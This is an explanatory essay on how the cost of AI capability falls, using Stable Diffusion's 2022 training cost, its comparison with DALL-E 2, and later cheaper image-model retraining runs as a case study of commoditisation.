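# The falling cost of AI capability, and what Stable Diffusion shows about how fast models become commodities

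## What it means for AI to get cheaper

The cost of AI capability is the money it takes to build or use an AI model that performs at a given level. That cost usually falls fast after a model first reaches that level. The best-known case is Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Its makers released it for anyone to download in August 2022, a few months after OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, a closed product that did much the same job. People soon cited this as a forecast for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

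"AI is getting cheaper" can mean at least three things. An old capability can get cheap, so that buyers now pay little for what was remarkable two years ago. The newest capability can get cheap. Or the companies making models can lose their pricing power, the ability to charge well above their costs. Evidence for one of these mostly doesn't establish the others, though people often use it as if it did.

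### Building a model and running it

Training is the one-off computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model, which costs money each time. Rented computing is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI work. Running 1,000 of these chips for 100 hours uses 100,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $200,000 at a hypothetical rate of $2 per GPU-hour. Published training costs often cover only the final run and leave out failed runs, salaries and data.

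Buyers of language models usually pay by the token rather than by the GPU-hour. A token is a fragment of text that OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts at about three-quarters of an English word. Input and output have separate rates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, lists $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. A request with 10,000 tokens of input and a 2,000-token answer costs 8 cents for the input and 8 cents for the output. Reusing text that the model has already processed (a "cache read") costs 20 cents per million tokens. If 9,000 of those 10,000 input tokens came from the cache, the input would cost about 1 cent.

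Output costs more than input because a model takes in a prompt in one parallel pass but writes one token at a time, and each new token needs a full pass that reads the entire model from memory. According to PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, providers batch requests so that one read of the weights serves many customers. A provider with busy machines therefore has a much lower cost per token than one whose identical machines sit half idle. Outsiders normally see only the price a provider charges, not its costs, so they can't tell whether a price drop comes from better hardware, busier machines, or a thinner margin.

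Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. One way is to train a small model on far more data than its size would ordinarily justify. Another is distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson for a rough estimate that cutting inference computation tenfold takes ten to a hundred times more training computation. A falling price per token is therefore weak evidence that models have become cheaper to build, and may even accompany a larger training bill.

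Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also helps followers catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned (further trained) highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art ones. But distillation relies on an existing model's outputs, so it cannot directly produce a model better than any that exists.

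An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, though the licence may restrict how they use it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition that also requires a full account of the model's architecture and enough code to run it on any input. Customers of a closed model send text in and get text back, but can't see how the model produced it. This affects prices because any company with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, if the licence allows it, and undercut the developer without having paid for the training.

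### An old level and the newest one

The fixed-capability price is the lowest price of a stated level of performance on a given date. Epoch AI, a research group, measures it by choosing a score on a benchmark (a standard test), such as the score GPT-4 achieved, and finding the cheapest model that does at least that well on each of a series of dates. The frontier price is the price of using the frontier model, the most capable model of the day, whose level of performance keeps rising.

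The two can move in opposite directions for years. The table below uses invented figures to show the cost of running each model through the same set of test questions.

| | Best score available | Cost with the best model | Cheapest way to score 50 | Cheapest way to score 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | $100 | $100 | none |
| After one year | 70 | $300 | $10 | $300 |
| After two years | 85 | $900 | $1 | $30 |

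The cost of getting a score of 50 has fallen tenfold a year, while the cost of using the best model has tripled each year. This can happen even as tokens get cheaper. If tokens cost a tenth of what they did a year ago, but the new best model uses thirty times as many because it reasons at length before it answers, the bill triples. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *The Price of Progress* with a tenfold fall in price and a hundredfold rise in the inference required, and they find both trends in real prices.

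The price per token of frontier models can fall too. Fable 5.2 launched at prices 20% below the $10 and $50 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for its weaker predecessor, Fable 5.1. Whether a given job got cheaper depends on how many tokens the new model uses for it. OpenAI warns its customers that models can split the same text into tokens differently and generate different amounts of reasoning, which customers pay for as output even though it doesn't appear in the answer. Price per task is a better measure wherever the data exist.

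Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their whole dataset of a developer changing the token price of an existing closed model. For closed models, the price of a given level of capability therefore falls mostly because new, cheaper models reach that level. It falls in steps, and only for buyers who switch models. A firm that keeps using a two-year-old model will probably keep paying what it paid two years ago.

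To compare falls over different periods, convert each to an annual factor:

annual factor = (old price / new price)^(1/years)

If a price falls from $20 to 50 cents in eighteen months, it falls by a factor of 40 overall, which is a factor of 40^(1/1.5), or about 11.7, per year. A tenfold annual fall is the same as a 90% fall, and a 30% fall is a factor of about 1.4.

Converting a price drop to an annual rate needs care when the period is short. A fourfold drop in three months converts to an annual factor of 4^4, or 256, although nobody has observed the price for a full year. This is one reason to be wary of the top of Epoch AI's range, which runs from 9 to 900 times a year depending on the test and the score. Epoch AI notes that the fastest drops were recent and might not persist.

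A year's fall in price can be split into factors that multiply together. One is algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same performance with less computation, through better methods or data. If algorithmic progress contributes a factor of 3, better chips 1.4, and slimmer margins 1.2, the price falls about fivefold. A fivefold fall in price therefore doesn't mean the technology has improved fivefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* corrects for this before using price data, because raw prices mix efficiency gains with changes in hardware and pricing, and with the extra training used to make a model cheap to run.

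### Paying for attempts and paying for results

Models fail, so the price of an attempt is not yet the price of a result. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use a simple correction:

cost per success = cost of one attempt / probability that it succeeds

If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, a buyer needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time therefore needs an average of 50 attempts, or $5, per solved task. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time needs an average of 1.25 attempts, or $1.25, which is a quarter of the cost even though each attempt is ten times the price. If a model has no chance of solving the task, its cost per success is infinite, however low the price per attempt.

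The formula makes weak models look cheaper than they are because it omits the cost of checking which attempt worked. If each check costs 50 cents, a solved task costs $30 with the cheap model and about $1.88 with the expensive one. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that lacks a necessary fact will probably still lack it on the fiftieth try. A 50% success rate over a hundred problems might mean a 50% chance on each, or certain success on fifty and no chance on the rest. In the second case, paying for more attempts solves no more problems.

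Erol and colleagues avoid infinite costs by letting the buyer use a human expert whenever the expert is cheaper. By their measure, which model is cheaper depends on the task. On problems from a hard American mathematics competition, a correct answer cost an average of $14.67 for a buyer using GPT-4o mini, a lightweight model, and $2.85 for one using o1, a reasoning model with a far higher price per token. Most of the $14.67 is presumably the expert's fee. On two-digit addition, which small models rarely get wrong, o1 was the more expensive of the two, and it cost roughly 400 times as much per correct sum as the cheapest small model.

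### When a product becomes a commodity

Commoditisation is the process by which rival products become interchangeable, so that buyers choose on price and margins shrink. *Toward an Understanding of Industry Commoditization* (Reimann, Schilke and Thomas, 2010) lists four features of the process: more homogeneous products, more price-sensitive customers, lower switching costs, and a more stable industry. *Measuring Product Commoditization* (Wagner, Sepúlveda Simon and Enke) looks at single products from the consumer's side and gives a similar list, with the importance of the brand in place of stability.

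Three tests for AI models follow fairly directly from these definitions.

- Interchangeability: for the job in hand, a buyer could replace one model with a rival's and get results that are about as good.
- Free switching: buyers can make that replacement without much expense or delay, and they do make it when a rival is cheaper.
- Price near the cost of serving: what the buyer pays comes down towards what the provider spends on inference.

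Stability is hard to judge in a market this young, so it isn't one of the tests. Sensitivity to price is hard to observe directly, so the test on price is based on its effect on margins. If buyers care mainly about price and rivals can supply the same thing, competition should remove most of the margin. That would be serious for developers, because a price that only covers inference contributes nothing towards the cost of training. This test is also the hardest to apply from outside because, as PitchBook notes, providers' costs are mostly hidden. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, which Gundlach and colleagues expect to sell without much markup over the cost of the chips, since anyone can host them. They therefore use the difference between open and closed price trends as a rough measure of competition.

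A low price alone does not pass any of these tests. Suppose a provider with no serious rival sees its cost of serving a million tokens fall from $8 to 80 cents, and cuts its price from $10 to $2. Customers now pay a fifth of what they did, but the provider's margin has risen from 20% to 60% of the price, and it has more pricing power than before. Conversely, crude oil is a commodity even when it is expensive.

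Falling prices are at best partial evidence that AI is becoming a commodity. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper about unequal access to computing power, considers whether AI will follow the usual path of capital-intensive technologies, from concentration among a few producers to "progressive commoditization", and treats the steep fall in inference prices as partial support. Those prices are for fixed levels of performance, so they show whether an old capability is getting cheaper, but not what margins sellers earn or how readily buyers switch.

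*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and training methods. The access effect is that training a model to a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can do it. The performance effect is that any given investment now achieves a higher level of performance. In this model, the biggest spenders keep their lead because they also benefit from the improvements, and advance further while other developers reach their previous level.

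The exception is a task where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and being slightly better at it is now worth almost nothing, so followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues point out that even then, an early leader may keep its position through network effects or economies of scale. Customers would then not be able to switch freely, even though the products were interchangeable. They also expect that where models compete head to head, as in trading or law, a small lead could bring disproportionately large rewards.

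Stable Diffusion is only one case, and it concerns images. Language models, and agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, would follow the same path only if several conditions held. Someone would have to keep releasing capable weights soon after the leading developers reach each new level, and running those weights would have to be cheap enough for rival hosts to compete. Buyers would have to be able to switch suppliers easily, and at some point they would have to find the older level good enough and stop paying extra for the newest. It is easy to imagine a picture that is good enough for a magazine page, but much less clear when an agent that writes software is good enough, because a somewhat better one finishes jobs that the older one cannot, however much the buyer spends.

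## How Stable Diffusion was made in 2022 and what it cost

OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in the spring of 2022 but at first let very few people use it. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, and from April it admitted 1,000 more people a week. On 20 July it started inviting a million people from its waiting list and began to charge. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), users got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy another 115 for $15. Each credit covered one prompt, which returned four pictures, so a paying user spent about 13 cents a prompt, or 3.3 cents a picture. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the model on their own machines, and apart from a few test customers, other companies couldn't build it into their products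 until November.

Midjourney, another closed image generator, reached its users through Discord, a group chat service. Stability AI, a London start-up run by former hedge-fund manager Emad Mostaque, also used Discord to give testers access to Stable Diffusion in early August. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reports that over 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million pictures a day. On 10 August the company offered the model to about 1,000 researchers, according to the news site ActuIA, and on 22 August it let anyone download the weights. The licence allowed commercial use but banned a list of harmful uses.

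Stability AI supplied the computing but didn't invent the method. Patrick Esser of Runway, a video and image software company, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, a German university, led the work. In a November 2022 interview, Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, Mostaque called his company a "catalyst" and said the two researchers had chosen the model's name.

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) described the method behind Stable Diffusion in December 2021, before OpenAI previewed DALL-E 2 in April 2022. The two projects ran in parallel, so the roughly four months between that preview and Stable Diffusion's release in August don't show how long a rival needed to copy DALL-E 2. The Stable Diffusion team did take ideas from the larger laboratories (Stability AI credits both DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen), but most of the design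 was already in place.

### Removing noise from a compressed picture

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. To train one, developers take a real picture, mix in random noise, and adjust a neural network until it can predict the noise they added:

noisy picture = α × picture + σ × noise

training error = (noise − predicted noise)², averaged over every number in the picture

The values of α and σ vary from one example to the next, so the network trains on images that range from slightly noisy to almost pure noise. Suppose one pixel has the value 0.5, the noise drawn for it is −1.2, α is 0.8 and σ is 0.6. The network receives 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1.2, or −0.32, along with the corresponding values for the other pixels. If it predicts −1.0 for the noise at that pixel, the squared error there is 0.04, and training adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error.

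To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing part of the predicted noise each time. Rombach and colleagues put the usual number of passes at 25 to 1,000. On one A100, then Nvidia's main data-centre processor, a leading model of the time took about five days to produce 50,000 pictures, or roughly 9 seconds each. Training the strongest models took 150 to 1,000 days of processor time on the V100, an older chip.

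Much of that computation goes into fine texture that could change without a viewer noticing, because a model that works directly on pixels has to process all of it at every pass. Latent diffusion avoids this by splitting the job in two. Developers first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks made up of an encoder that compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers and a decoder that turns the grid back into a picture that looks nearly the same. They then train the diffusion model on these grids alone. To generate a picture, the model makes all its passes on a small grid, and the decoder runs once at the end.

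For Stable Diffusion, CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the technical description that the researchers published with the weights, gives a compression factor of 8 in each direction and four numbers per position. For a 512 by 512 picture with three colour values per pixel:

512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers

64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers

The diffusion model therefore handles 48 times fewer numbers. Computation falls by a smaller factor, because the developers can use some of the saved computation for a wider network or more training examples.

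Rombach and colleagues tested how much compression saved by comparing their latent model with a leading pixel-based model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They scored both by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The latent model scored 3.60 after 271 V100-days of training, while the pixel model scored 4.59 after 962, about three and a half times as much compute. The 271 days leave out the autoencoder, which took another 29. A two-stage version of the pixel model, which draws a small picture and then enlarges it, scored 3.85 after 349 V100-days, so the latent model's total of 300 was a saving of about 14%. The gain in generation speed was larger, with the latent model producing 0.4 pictures a second and the single-stage pixel model 0.07.

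In a cleaner experiment, they trained networks of about the same size for the same number of steps on a single A100, changing only the degree of compression. After two million steps, the version with eightfold compression had an FID 38 points better than the version that worked on pixels. Memory probably explains much of the difference. The chip could fit only 7 pictures at once for the pixel version and 64 for the compressed version, so the compressed version trained on nine times as many pictures in the same number of steps. Compression can also go too far. At a factor of 32, the autoencoder threw away so much information that quality soon stopped improving.

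The prompt comes in through a text encoder, a network that turns words into lists of numbers. Inside the diffusion model, layers known as cross-attention relate each region of the picture to each word and pass on information from the words that bear on that region. A further technique, classifier-free guidance, runs the network both with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

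prediction used = prediction without prompt + s × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

With s above 1, the picture follows the prompt more closely. Guidance improved the FID of an early text-to-image model by Rombach and colleagues from 23.31 to 12.63 without making the model larger. It requires a second prediction at every step, so some of the quality comes from extra computation at inference instead of from training.

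That early model had 1.45 billion parameters, or weights. It scored 12.63, close to the 12.24 of GLIDE, OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter forerunner of DALL-E 2. Rombach and colleagues added this result when they revised their paper in April 2022, about four months before Stable Diffusion's release. By then, their university group, which trained nearly all its models on a single A100, had roughly matched a recent OpenAI model on this one measure.

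### Parts that were already free

For Stable Diffusion, the team replaced the text encoder it had trained for that earlier model with CLIP, a network that OpenAI, a competitor, had trained to match pictures with captions and then given away. The team kept CLIP's weights fixed, as Google had suggested in its Imagen paper, so the training run used no compute to train a text encoder.

The pictures were free as well. LAION, a German non-profit, had published an index of 5.85 billion pictures on the web with their captions. According to CompVis' model card, training began on the English-language part at low resolution, moved to 170 million larger pictures, and finished on subsets that a scoring program had rated as attractive. The scoring program drew on ratings from Stable Diffusion's early testers. The training steps that led to version 1.4, which Stability AI recommended at release, add up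 to about 1.17 million. Each step used 2,048 pictures, so the model was shown about 2.4 billion pictures, counting repeats.

"Free" here means that the developers did not pay for the training pictures. Willison, a software developer, pointed out in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) that many of the pictures were copyrighted and that their creators had not consented. A developer that had to license its training pictures would have a cost that the 2022 figures don't include.

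### The $600,000 run

The famous number comes from Mostaque's posts on Twitter. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* reports his account: 256 A100s, about 150,000 hours of processor time, and a market price of about $600,000. The model card gives the same hours and the same number of processors, rented from Amazon. From these figures:

$600,000 / 150,000 GPU-hours = $4 per GPU-hour

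150,000 GPU-hours / 256 GPUs = 586 hours, or about 24 days

Twenty-four days fits Stability AI's statement in August that it had trained the model "over the last month". Another rough check comes from a post by Mostaque, which Willison quoted a week after the release. Mostaque said that every 36 hours his company now used as much computing as Stable Diffusion had taken. Stability AI had a cluster of 4,000 A100s, which would supply 144,000 GPU-hours in that time. All these numbers come from people involved in the project, so they are not independent evidence, but they agree with one another. The 150,000 hours are probably right for the final run.

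The dollar figure is less certain. Clark (2023), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 328*, puts the original price at around $300,000 and also cites Mostaque on Twitter. Accounts from closer to the time give about $600,000. These are The Decoder and dblalock (2023), a January newsletter sponsored by the training company MosaicML, which attributes the figure to Stability AI. If both figures refer to the same 150,000 hours, $300,000 implies $2 per GPU-hour. A customer renting thousands of processors on a long contract might well have paid that rate, so the lower figure could be closer to what Stability AI actually paid, or it could be a mistake. There is no sign that it refers to a smaller run, and $600,000 is the better estimate of what the same computing would have cost an ordinary customer in 2022. The choice of figure affects measurements of later progress, because the $160,000 cost of MosaicML's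 first retraining is just over a quarter of $600,000 but more than half of $300,000.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew what DALL-E 2 had cost, so the usual comparison with Stable Diffusion's $600,000 rests on a single post of 13 July 2022, in which Mostaque wrote that DALL-E 2 was "probably 1m A100 hours". At $4 an hour that would be $4 million, or nearly seven times as much as Stable Diffusion. Mostaque was guessing, and as a competitor he had an interest in making DALL-E 2 look expensive. He also counted DALL-E 2 "end to end", including its encoder and the parts that enlarge the picture, whereas the 150,000 hours for Stable Diffusion leave out the training of CLIP. The ratio is therefore too unreliable to show how fast costs were falling.

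### What the figure leaves out

The $600,000 is the rental value of the final run, and the experiments before it used much more computing time. In a public conversation with the investor Elad Gil in autumn 2022 (Gil 2023, *Emad Mostaque, CEO of Stability AI, Fireside Chat w/ Elad Gil*), Mostaque said that the official number was 150,000 A100-hours but the real one was closer to two million, because the company had let people experiment. He didn't break down the larger figure, which may include work on models other than Stable Diffusion. He also said that Stability AI had spent 1.2 million A100-hours on OpenCLIP, an openly built counterpart to the encoder that OpenAI had given away. That gives a rough idea of how much computing time the free encoder saved, although OpenCLIP was a larger effort than a simple replacement would have needed.

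The table uses the same rate of $4 an hour for each of these. The autoencoder entry is based on the 66 V100-days that Rombach and colleagues report for an autoencoder with eightfold compression, converted using their estimate that an A100 is 2.2 times as fast as a V100.

| Work | A100-hours | Value at $4 an hour | Where the hours come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder like Stable Diffusion's | about 720 | about $2,900 | Rombach and colleagues, converted |
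| Final run of Stable Diffusion | 150,000 | $600,000 | Model card and Mostaque |
| DALL-E 2 | 1 million | $4 million | Mostaque's guess |
| OpenCLIP | 1.2 million | $4.8 million | Mostaque, in conversation |
| Stability AI's total with experiments | about 2 million | about $8 million | Mostaque, in conversation |

If the two million hours are even roughly right, the project used more than ten times the computing of the headline run. That is also more than Mostaque's guess for DALL-E 2, though OpenAI presumably had failed experiments too, so that comparison isn't fair either. Leaving out the experiments changes the estimate by an order of magnitude, while leaving out the autoencoder hardly affects it.

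The $600,000 does not include salaries either. Stability AI was not responsible for all of them, since the German economics ministry and the German Research Foundation supported the 2021 paper and Esser worked for Runway. The figure also excludes LAION's staff, the selection of the training pictures, the safety work before release, and the cost of letting thousands of testers make 1.7 million pictures a day. The Decoder saw the $600,000 as good news for smaller companies, but expected staff and data to be the main expense in building such models.

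None of this makes the number wrong. It is roughly what a competent team would have paid for computing in 2022 if it already had the design, the encoder, the data and the settings that worked. That makes it useful for estimating the cost of building a similar model later, but a poor guide to the cost of developing the first one.

### How good it was beside DALL-E 2

Showing that a capability has become cheap requires comparing two products of equal quality, and in August 2022 most observers thought DALL-E 2 was still ahead of Stable Diffusion. The Decoder judged DALL-E 2's performance better. Rickard, in the two-part essay *The Commoditization of Large Language Models*, completed that month, found that the models still differed in how well they responded to prompts and that "DALL-E is still the best". Both were otherwise arguing that Stable Diffusion was a serious threat to OpenAI, which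 makes their concession more believable.

The model card lists several weaknesses. Stable Diffusion could not write legible text in images. It did badly on prompts that specify how objects relate, such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere, and it often got faces and people wrong. Prompts in languages other than English worked much less well.

These are impressions and admissions, though, not measurements. The card compares versions of Stable Diffusion with one another on 10,000 captions but includes no test against DALL-E 2. Without one, we can't calculate a fixed-capability price for DALL-E 2's level of quality in August 2022. But people could see that something somewhat worse had become available for almost nothing.

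Stable Diffusion was already more useful than DALL-E for one task, making a picture with a particular layout. Users could give it a crude sketch along with the prompt, and it would produce a finished picture with the same layout. Willison had tried to recreate photographs with DALL-E using text alone and had never managed to get the composition right. Stable Diffusion followed prompts less accurately, but with a sketch to start from, it could still produce the picture the user wanted.

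### The first weeks after release

Anyone with a decent gaming computer could run the model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* gives its memory use as 6.9 gigabytes on the graphics card, and The Decoder soon reported that 5.1 gigabytes was enough. People without such a card could use Stability AI's website, DreamStudio, where 1,000 prompts cost about $12. If each prompt returned one picture, that was about 1.2 cents a picture, compared with OpenAI's 3.3 cents. People who already owned a suitable computer saved much more, because they paid only for electricity.

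By 29 August, a week after the release, Willison could list several projects by outside developers: a graphical interface that ran on the user's own computer, a Photoshop plugin in development, instructions for running the model on Apple laptops, and an experiment that redrew a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* frame by frame. Two other companies, Replicate and Hugging Face, were already hosting the model in a browser. This matters for pricing power because, within days, Stability AI was competing with other sellers of its own model.

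Open release also removed the kind of control OpenAI had over what people made. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and DreamStudio all blocked certain prompts. The downloadable version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that users could adjust, and The Decoder described the local version as running without restrictions. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported controversy over this before the public release, mainly about fake images of public figures. The lack of a filter appealed to some users, which makes it harder to attribute the model's popularity to price alone.

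OpenAI did not immediately cut DALL-E's price in response. Rickard noted in August that it hadn't changed, although OpenAI had made GPT-3, its language model, cheaper. When the company dropped its waiting list in September, it had more than 1.5 million users making over 2 million pictures a day. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million users and 4 million pictures a day by 3 November, when the company opened the model to outside developers. Usage of the paid product doubled in the weeks after a free rival appeared. Users clearly did not leave in large numbers, but the growth doesn't show that Stable Diffusion did OpenAI no harm, because dropping the waiting list must explain part of it.

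### What observers concluded in 2022

Rickard argued that AI developers were losing two "moats", the advantages that keep competitors away from a profitable firm. The advantage of scale was shrinking because newer models were smaller. The first version of OpenAI's image model had 12 billion parameters and the second had 3.5 billion (plus 1.5 billion for a part that raises the resolution), while Stable Diffusion had 890 million. The advantage of cost had nearly disappeared, because a newcomer could train a model on public data for under $600,000. Rickard expected the models to converge in quality because nobody had data that the others lacked.

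The parameter counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the drop, from 12 billion to 3.5 billion, happened inside OpenAI. Better methods had let the leader build a smaller model too, and a leader can put the savings into a better product, which is the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. A model's size also doesn't determine its training cost, since developers can train a small model for a very long time. Rickard's point about cost is stronger, but it concerns the cost of entering the market, not whether an entrant can then charge a profitable price. The essay's title was about language models, but its main evidence came from image models. By the next year, people were generalizing from image models to language models in much more prominent places.

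Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and teacher, drew a different lesson from the release. In *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI* (2022), he called it a landmark event and compared image generators with cheap smartphone cameras, which had multiplied the number of photographs and left expensive cameras with a tiny share of them. His comparison is a prediction about use, and it is compatible with high prices at the top of the market because, as he said, expensive cameras still had a role.

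Mostaque didn't expect open models to catch up permanently. He told Weights & Biases in November that "open source will always lag closed source", because a closed developer can take whatever is public and add to it. He said Midjourney had done this by mixing Stable Diffusion into its third version, before building a completely different fourth. He also thought that if several companies' models converged and an open one existed alongside them, the value had to lie somewhere other than the models. This view suited his business, since Stability AI planned to earn its money by adapting models to the archives of media companies. Investors liked the theory at the time. One of the company's eventual backers made contact about ten days after the test version appeared, according to Fortune (2024), though the company's finances later worsened considerably.

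### How far one case can carry the argument

Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022 showed that developers outside a few rich laboratories could produce an image model close to the best. Before then it was reasonable to think they couldn't, but a single example is enough to show that something is possible.

The rate at which costs fell is harder to establish, because the first cost is a rival's guess and the models differed in quality. The delay before an open competitor appeared also depends on the starting date. It was over four months from DALL-E 2's preview in April, but only 33 days from OpenAI's first paid access in July. If the count starts when the method behind Stable Diffusion was published, its developers had started before DALL-E 2, the product they were supposedly following.

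Generalising from this case is even riskier, because it depended on several unusual conditions. The central method was public, and the German state had partly paid for it. OpenAI had released the text encoder. A non-profit had collected the pictures. A company with access to thousands of processors was willing to give the result away. If any one of these conditions had been missing, an open model might have come much later or been much worse. People also remember this case because it was so striking, and a capability that stayed expensive for years would not have become a well-known example.

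Stable Diffusion's design and data were public, so other teams could train the same kind of model again and publish what they spent. Comparing those figures with Stable Diffusion's original cost would improve on the 2022 comparison because it wouldn't rely on a guess about DALL-E 2.

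## Experiments that retrained image models for less

The retraining runs since 2022 come closest to a controlled test of how fast an old capability gets cheaper, because outsiders can inspect the methods and compare the results.

### The runs and their bills

In early 2023, the training company MosaicML worked out how to train Stable Diffusion for $160,000. By May, as Clark reported, it had cut the cost to under $50,000. Patel, Yuen and colleagues report in *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)* that they spent $47,700 on a model comparable to Stable Diffusion 2. They estimated from the measured speed of their software that training on as many images as the original would take 21,000 A100-hours and cost just under $42,000, excluding evaluation and hardware failures. That is $2 per A100-hour, half the rate used for Stable Diffusion's $600,000 figure. If MosaicML priced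 its first figure the same way, the lower hourly rate accounts for a factor of two in the apparent 3.75-fold saving from $600,000 to $160,000.

Later teams changed the design as well. *Würstchen* (Pernias, Rampas and colleagues, 2023) shrank each side of an image by a factor of 42 before training on it, compared with 8 for Stable Diffusion. Its headline training figure of 24,602 A100-hours excludes another 11,000 for a second model that restores the lost detail.

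Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PixArt-α*, trained their model for 26 days on 64 V100 chips, which are older than the A100. Assuming that an A100 is 2.2 times as fast as a V100, they converted this to 753 A100-days, or about 18,000 hours, and a cost of $28,400. They also consider a ratio of five, which would reduce the total to 332 A100-days. The later conference version of the paper gives 675 A100-days and $26,000. Chen and colleagues compare their $28,400 with $320,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but their figures imply a price of $1.57 per A100-hour for their own model and $2.13 for the older one. The saving is therefore elevenfold in dollars but about eightfold in hours.

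The best-known cheap run came in July 2024. In *Stretching Each Dollar*, Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained a model called MicroDiT for $1,890, in 2.6 days on eight H100s, Nvidia's successor to the A100. That figure excludes the cost of encoding the pictures and captions beforehand, which they treat as a one-time expense.

The cost has since fallen a little further. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *E-MMDiT*, trained a small model in 1.5 days on eight MI300X chips from their employer, AMD. They give no price, but 288 GPU-hours would cost less than $900 even at $3 an hour. This appears to be the cheapest training run for a general-purpose model with published test scores. The model in *MiniDog* (2026) trains in about an hour on four gaming cards, but it draws only dogs.

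*PRX Part 3* (2026) describes how Photoroom, a photo-editing software company, trained an image model in 24 hours on 32 H200s for about $1,500. The model produced pictures up to 1,024 pixels across, which the company called usable, with some odd anatomy and texture glitches. Photoroom's *PRX Pixel* explains that this run only tested the method, and that the company separately trained the 7-billion-parameter model it released. Nvidia provided the chips, so Photoroom did not pay the $1,500, which is their rental value for the run.

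Other recent teams spent much more. *Know, then Draw* (2026) reports about 6,600 H100-hours. *Z-Image* (2025), from Alibaba, is the clearest example of a larger open model with a published training cost. Training took 314,000 hours on H800s, a version of the H100, which comes to $628,000 at $2 an hour.

The table measures quality by FID, for which lower is better, and GenEval, for which higher is better. GenEval checks whether a picture matches the prompt in the kind and number of objects, their colours and their positions. All scores except E-MMDiT's come from Sehwag and colleagues. A dash marks a missing figure.

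| Run | Date | Hardware | GPU-hours | Cost | Training pictures | FID | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Aug 2022 | 256 A100s | 150,000 | $600,000 | about 2 billion | 11.18 (v1.5) | 0.43 (v1.5) |
| MosaicML, first | early 2023 | A100s | about 80,000* | $160,000 | – | – | – |
| MosaicML, second | spring 2023 | A100s | about 24,000* | $47,700 | 2.8 billion, with repeats | – | – |
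| Würstchen | June 2023 | A100s | 35,602 | about $71,000* | 1.7 billion, with repeats | 23.60 | – |
| PixArt-α | Oct 2023 | 64 V100s | about 18,000 (as A100s) | $28,400 | 25 million | 7.32 | 0.48 |
| MicroDiT | July 2024 | 8 H100s | 505 | $1,890 | 37 million | 12.66 | 0.46 |
| E-MMDiT | Oct 2025 | 8 MI300Xs | 288 | under $900* | 25 million | – | 0.66 |
| Z-Image | Nov 2025 | H800s | 314,000 | $628,000 | – | – | – |
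| Photoroom's test run | March 2026 | 32 H200s | 768 | $1,500 | three synthetic sets | – | – |

*Converted at $2 per GPU-hour, or $3 for E-MMDiT.

### Where the savings came from

MosaicML's techniques mostly let the same hardware do the same training faster. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and text encoder stay fixed while the diffusion model trains, but standard code runs them again each time training reuses a picture. Patel and colleagues ran them once in advance and stored the results, known as precomputed latents. By their count, this avoided encoding each picture and caption six more times.

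They also switched the normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The training error followed the same curve as before. The main benefit was lower memory use. Together with precomputing and a bug fix, this let each processor handle 16 pictures at a time instead of 4, and A100s work more efficiently on larger batches. To reduce overhead, they also split the work of updating the weights among the processors and computed a running average of the weights only during the last 50,000 of 1.4 million steps, because earlier steps contribute less than 1% to the final average.

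Together these changes made training 2.71 times as fast. Dividing that speedup among them would be partly arbitrary, because precomputing and low precision help largely by making room for the larger batches. Patel and colleagues put their total saving over Stability AI's reported figure at eightfold, so MosaicML had already gained a factor of about three before these changes. Some of that earlier gain may reflect overhead in Stability AI's total rather than better software.

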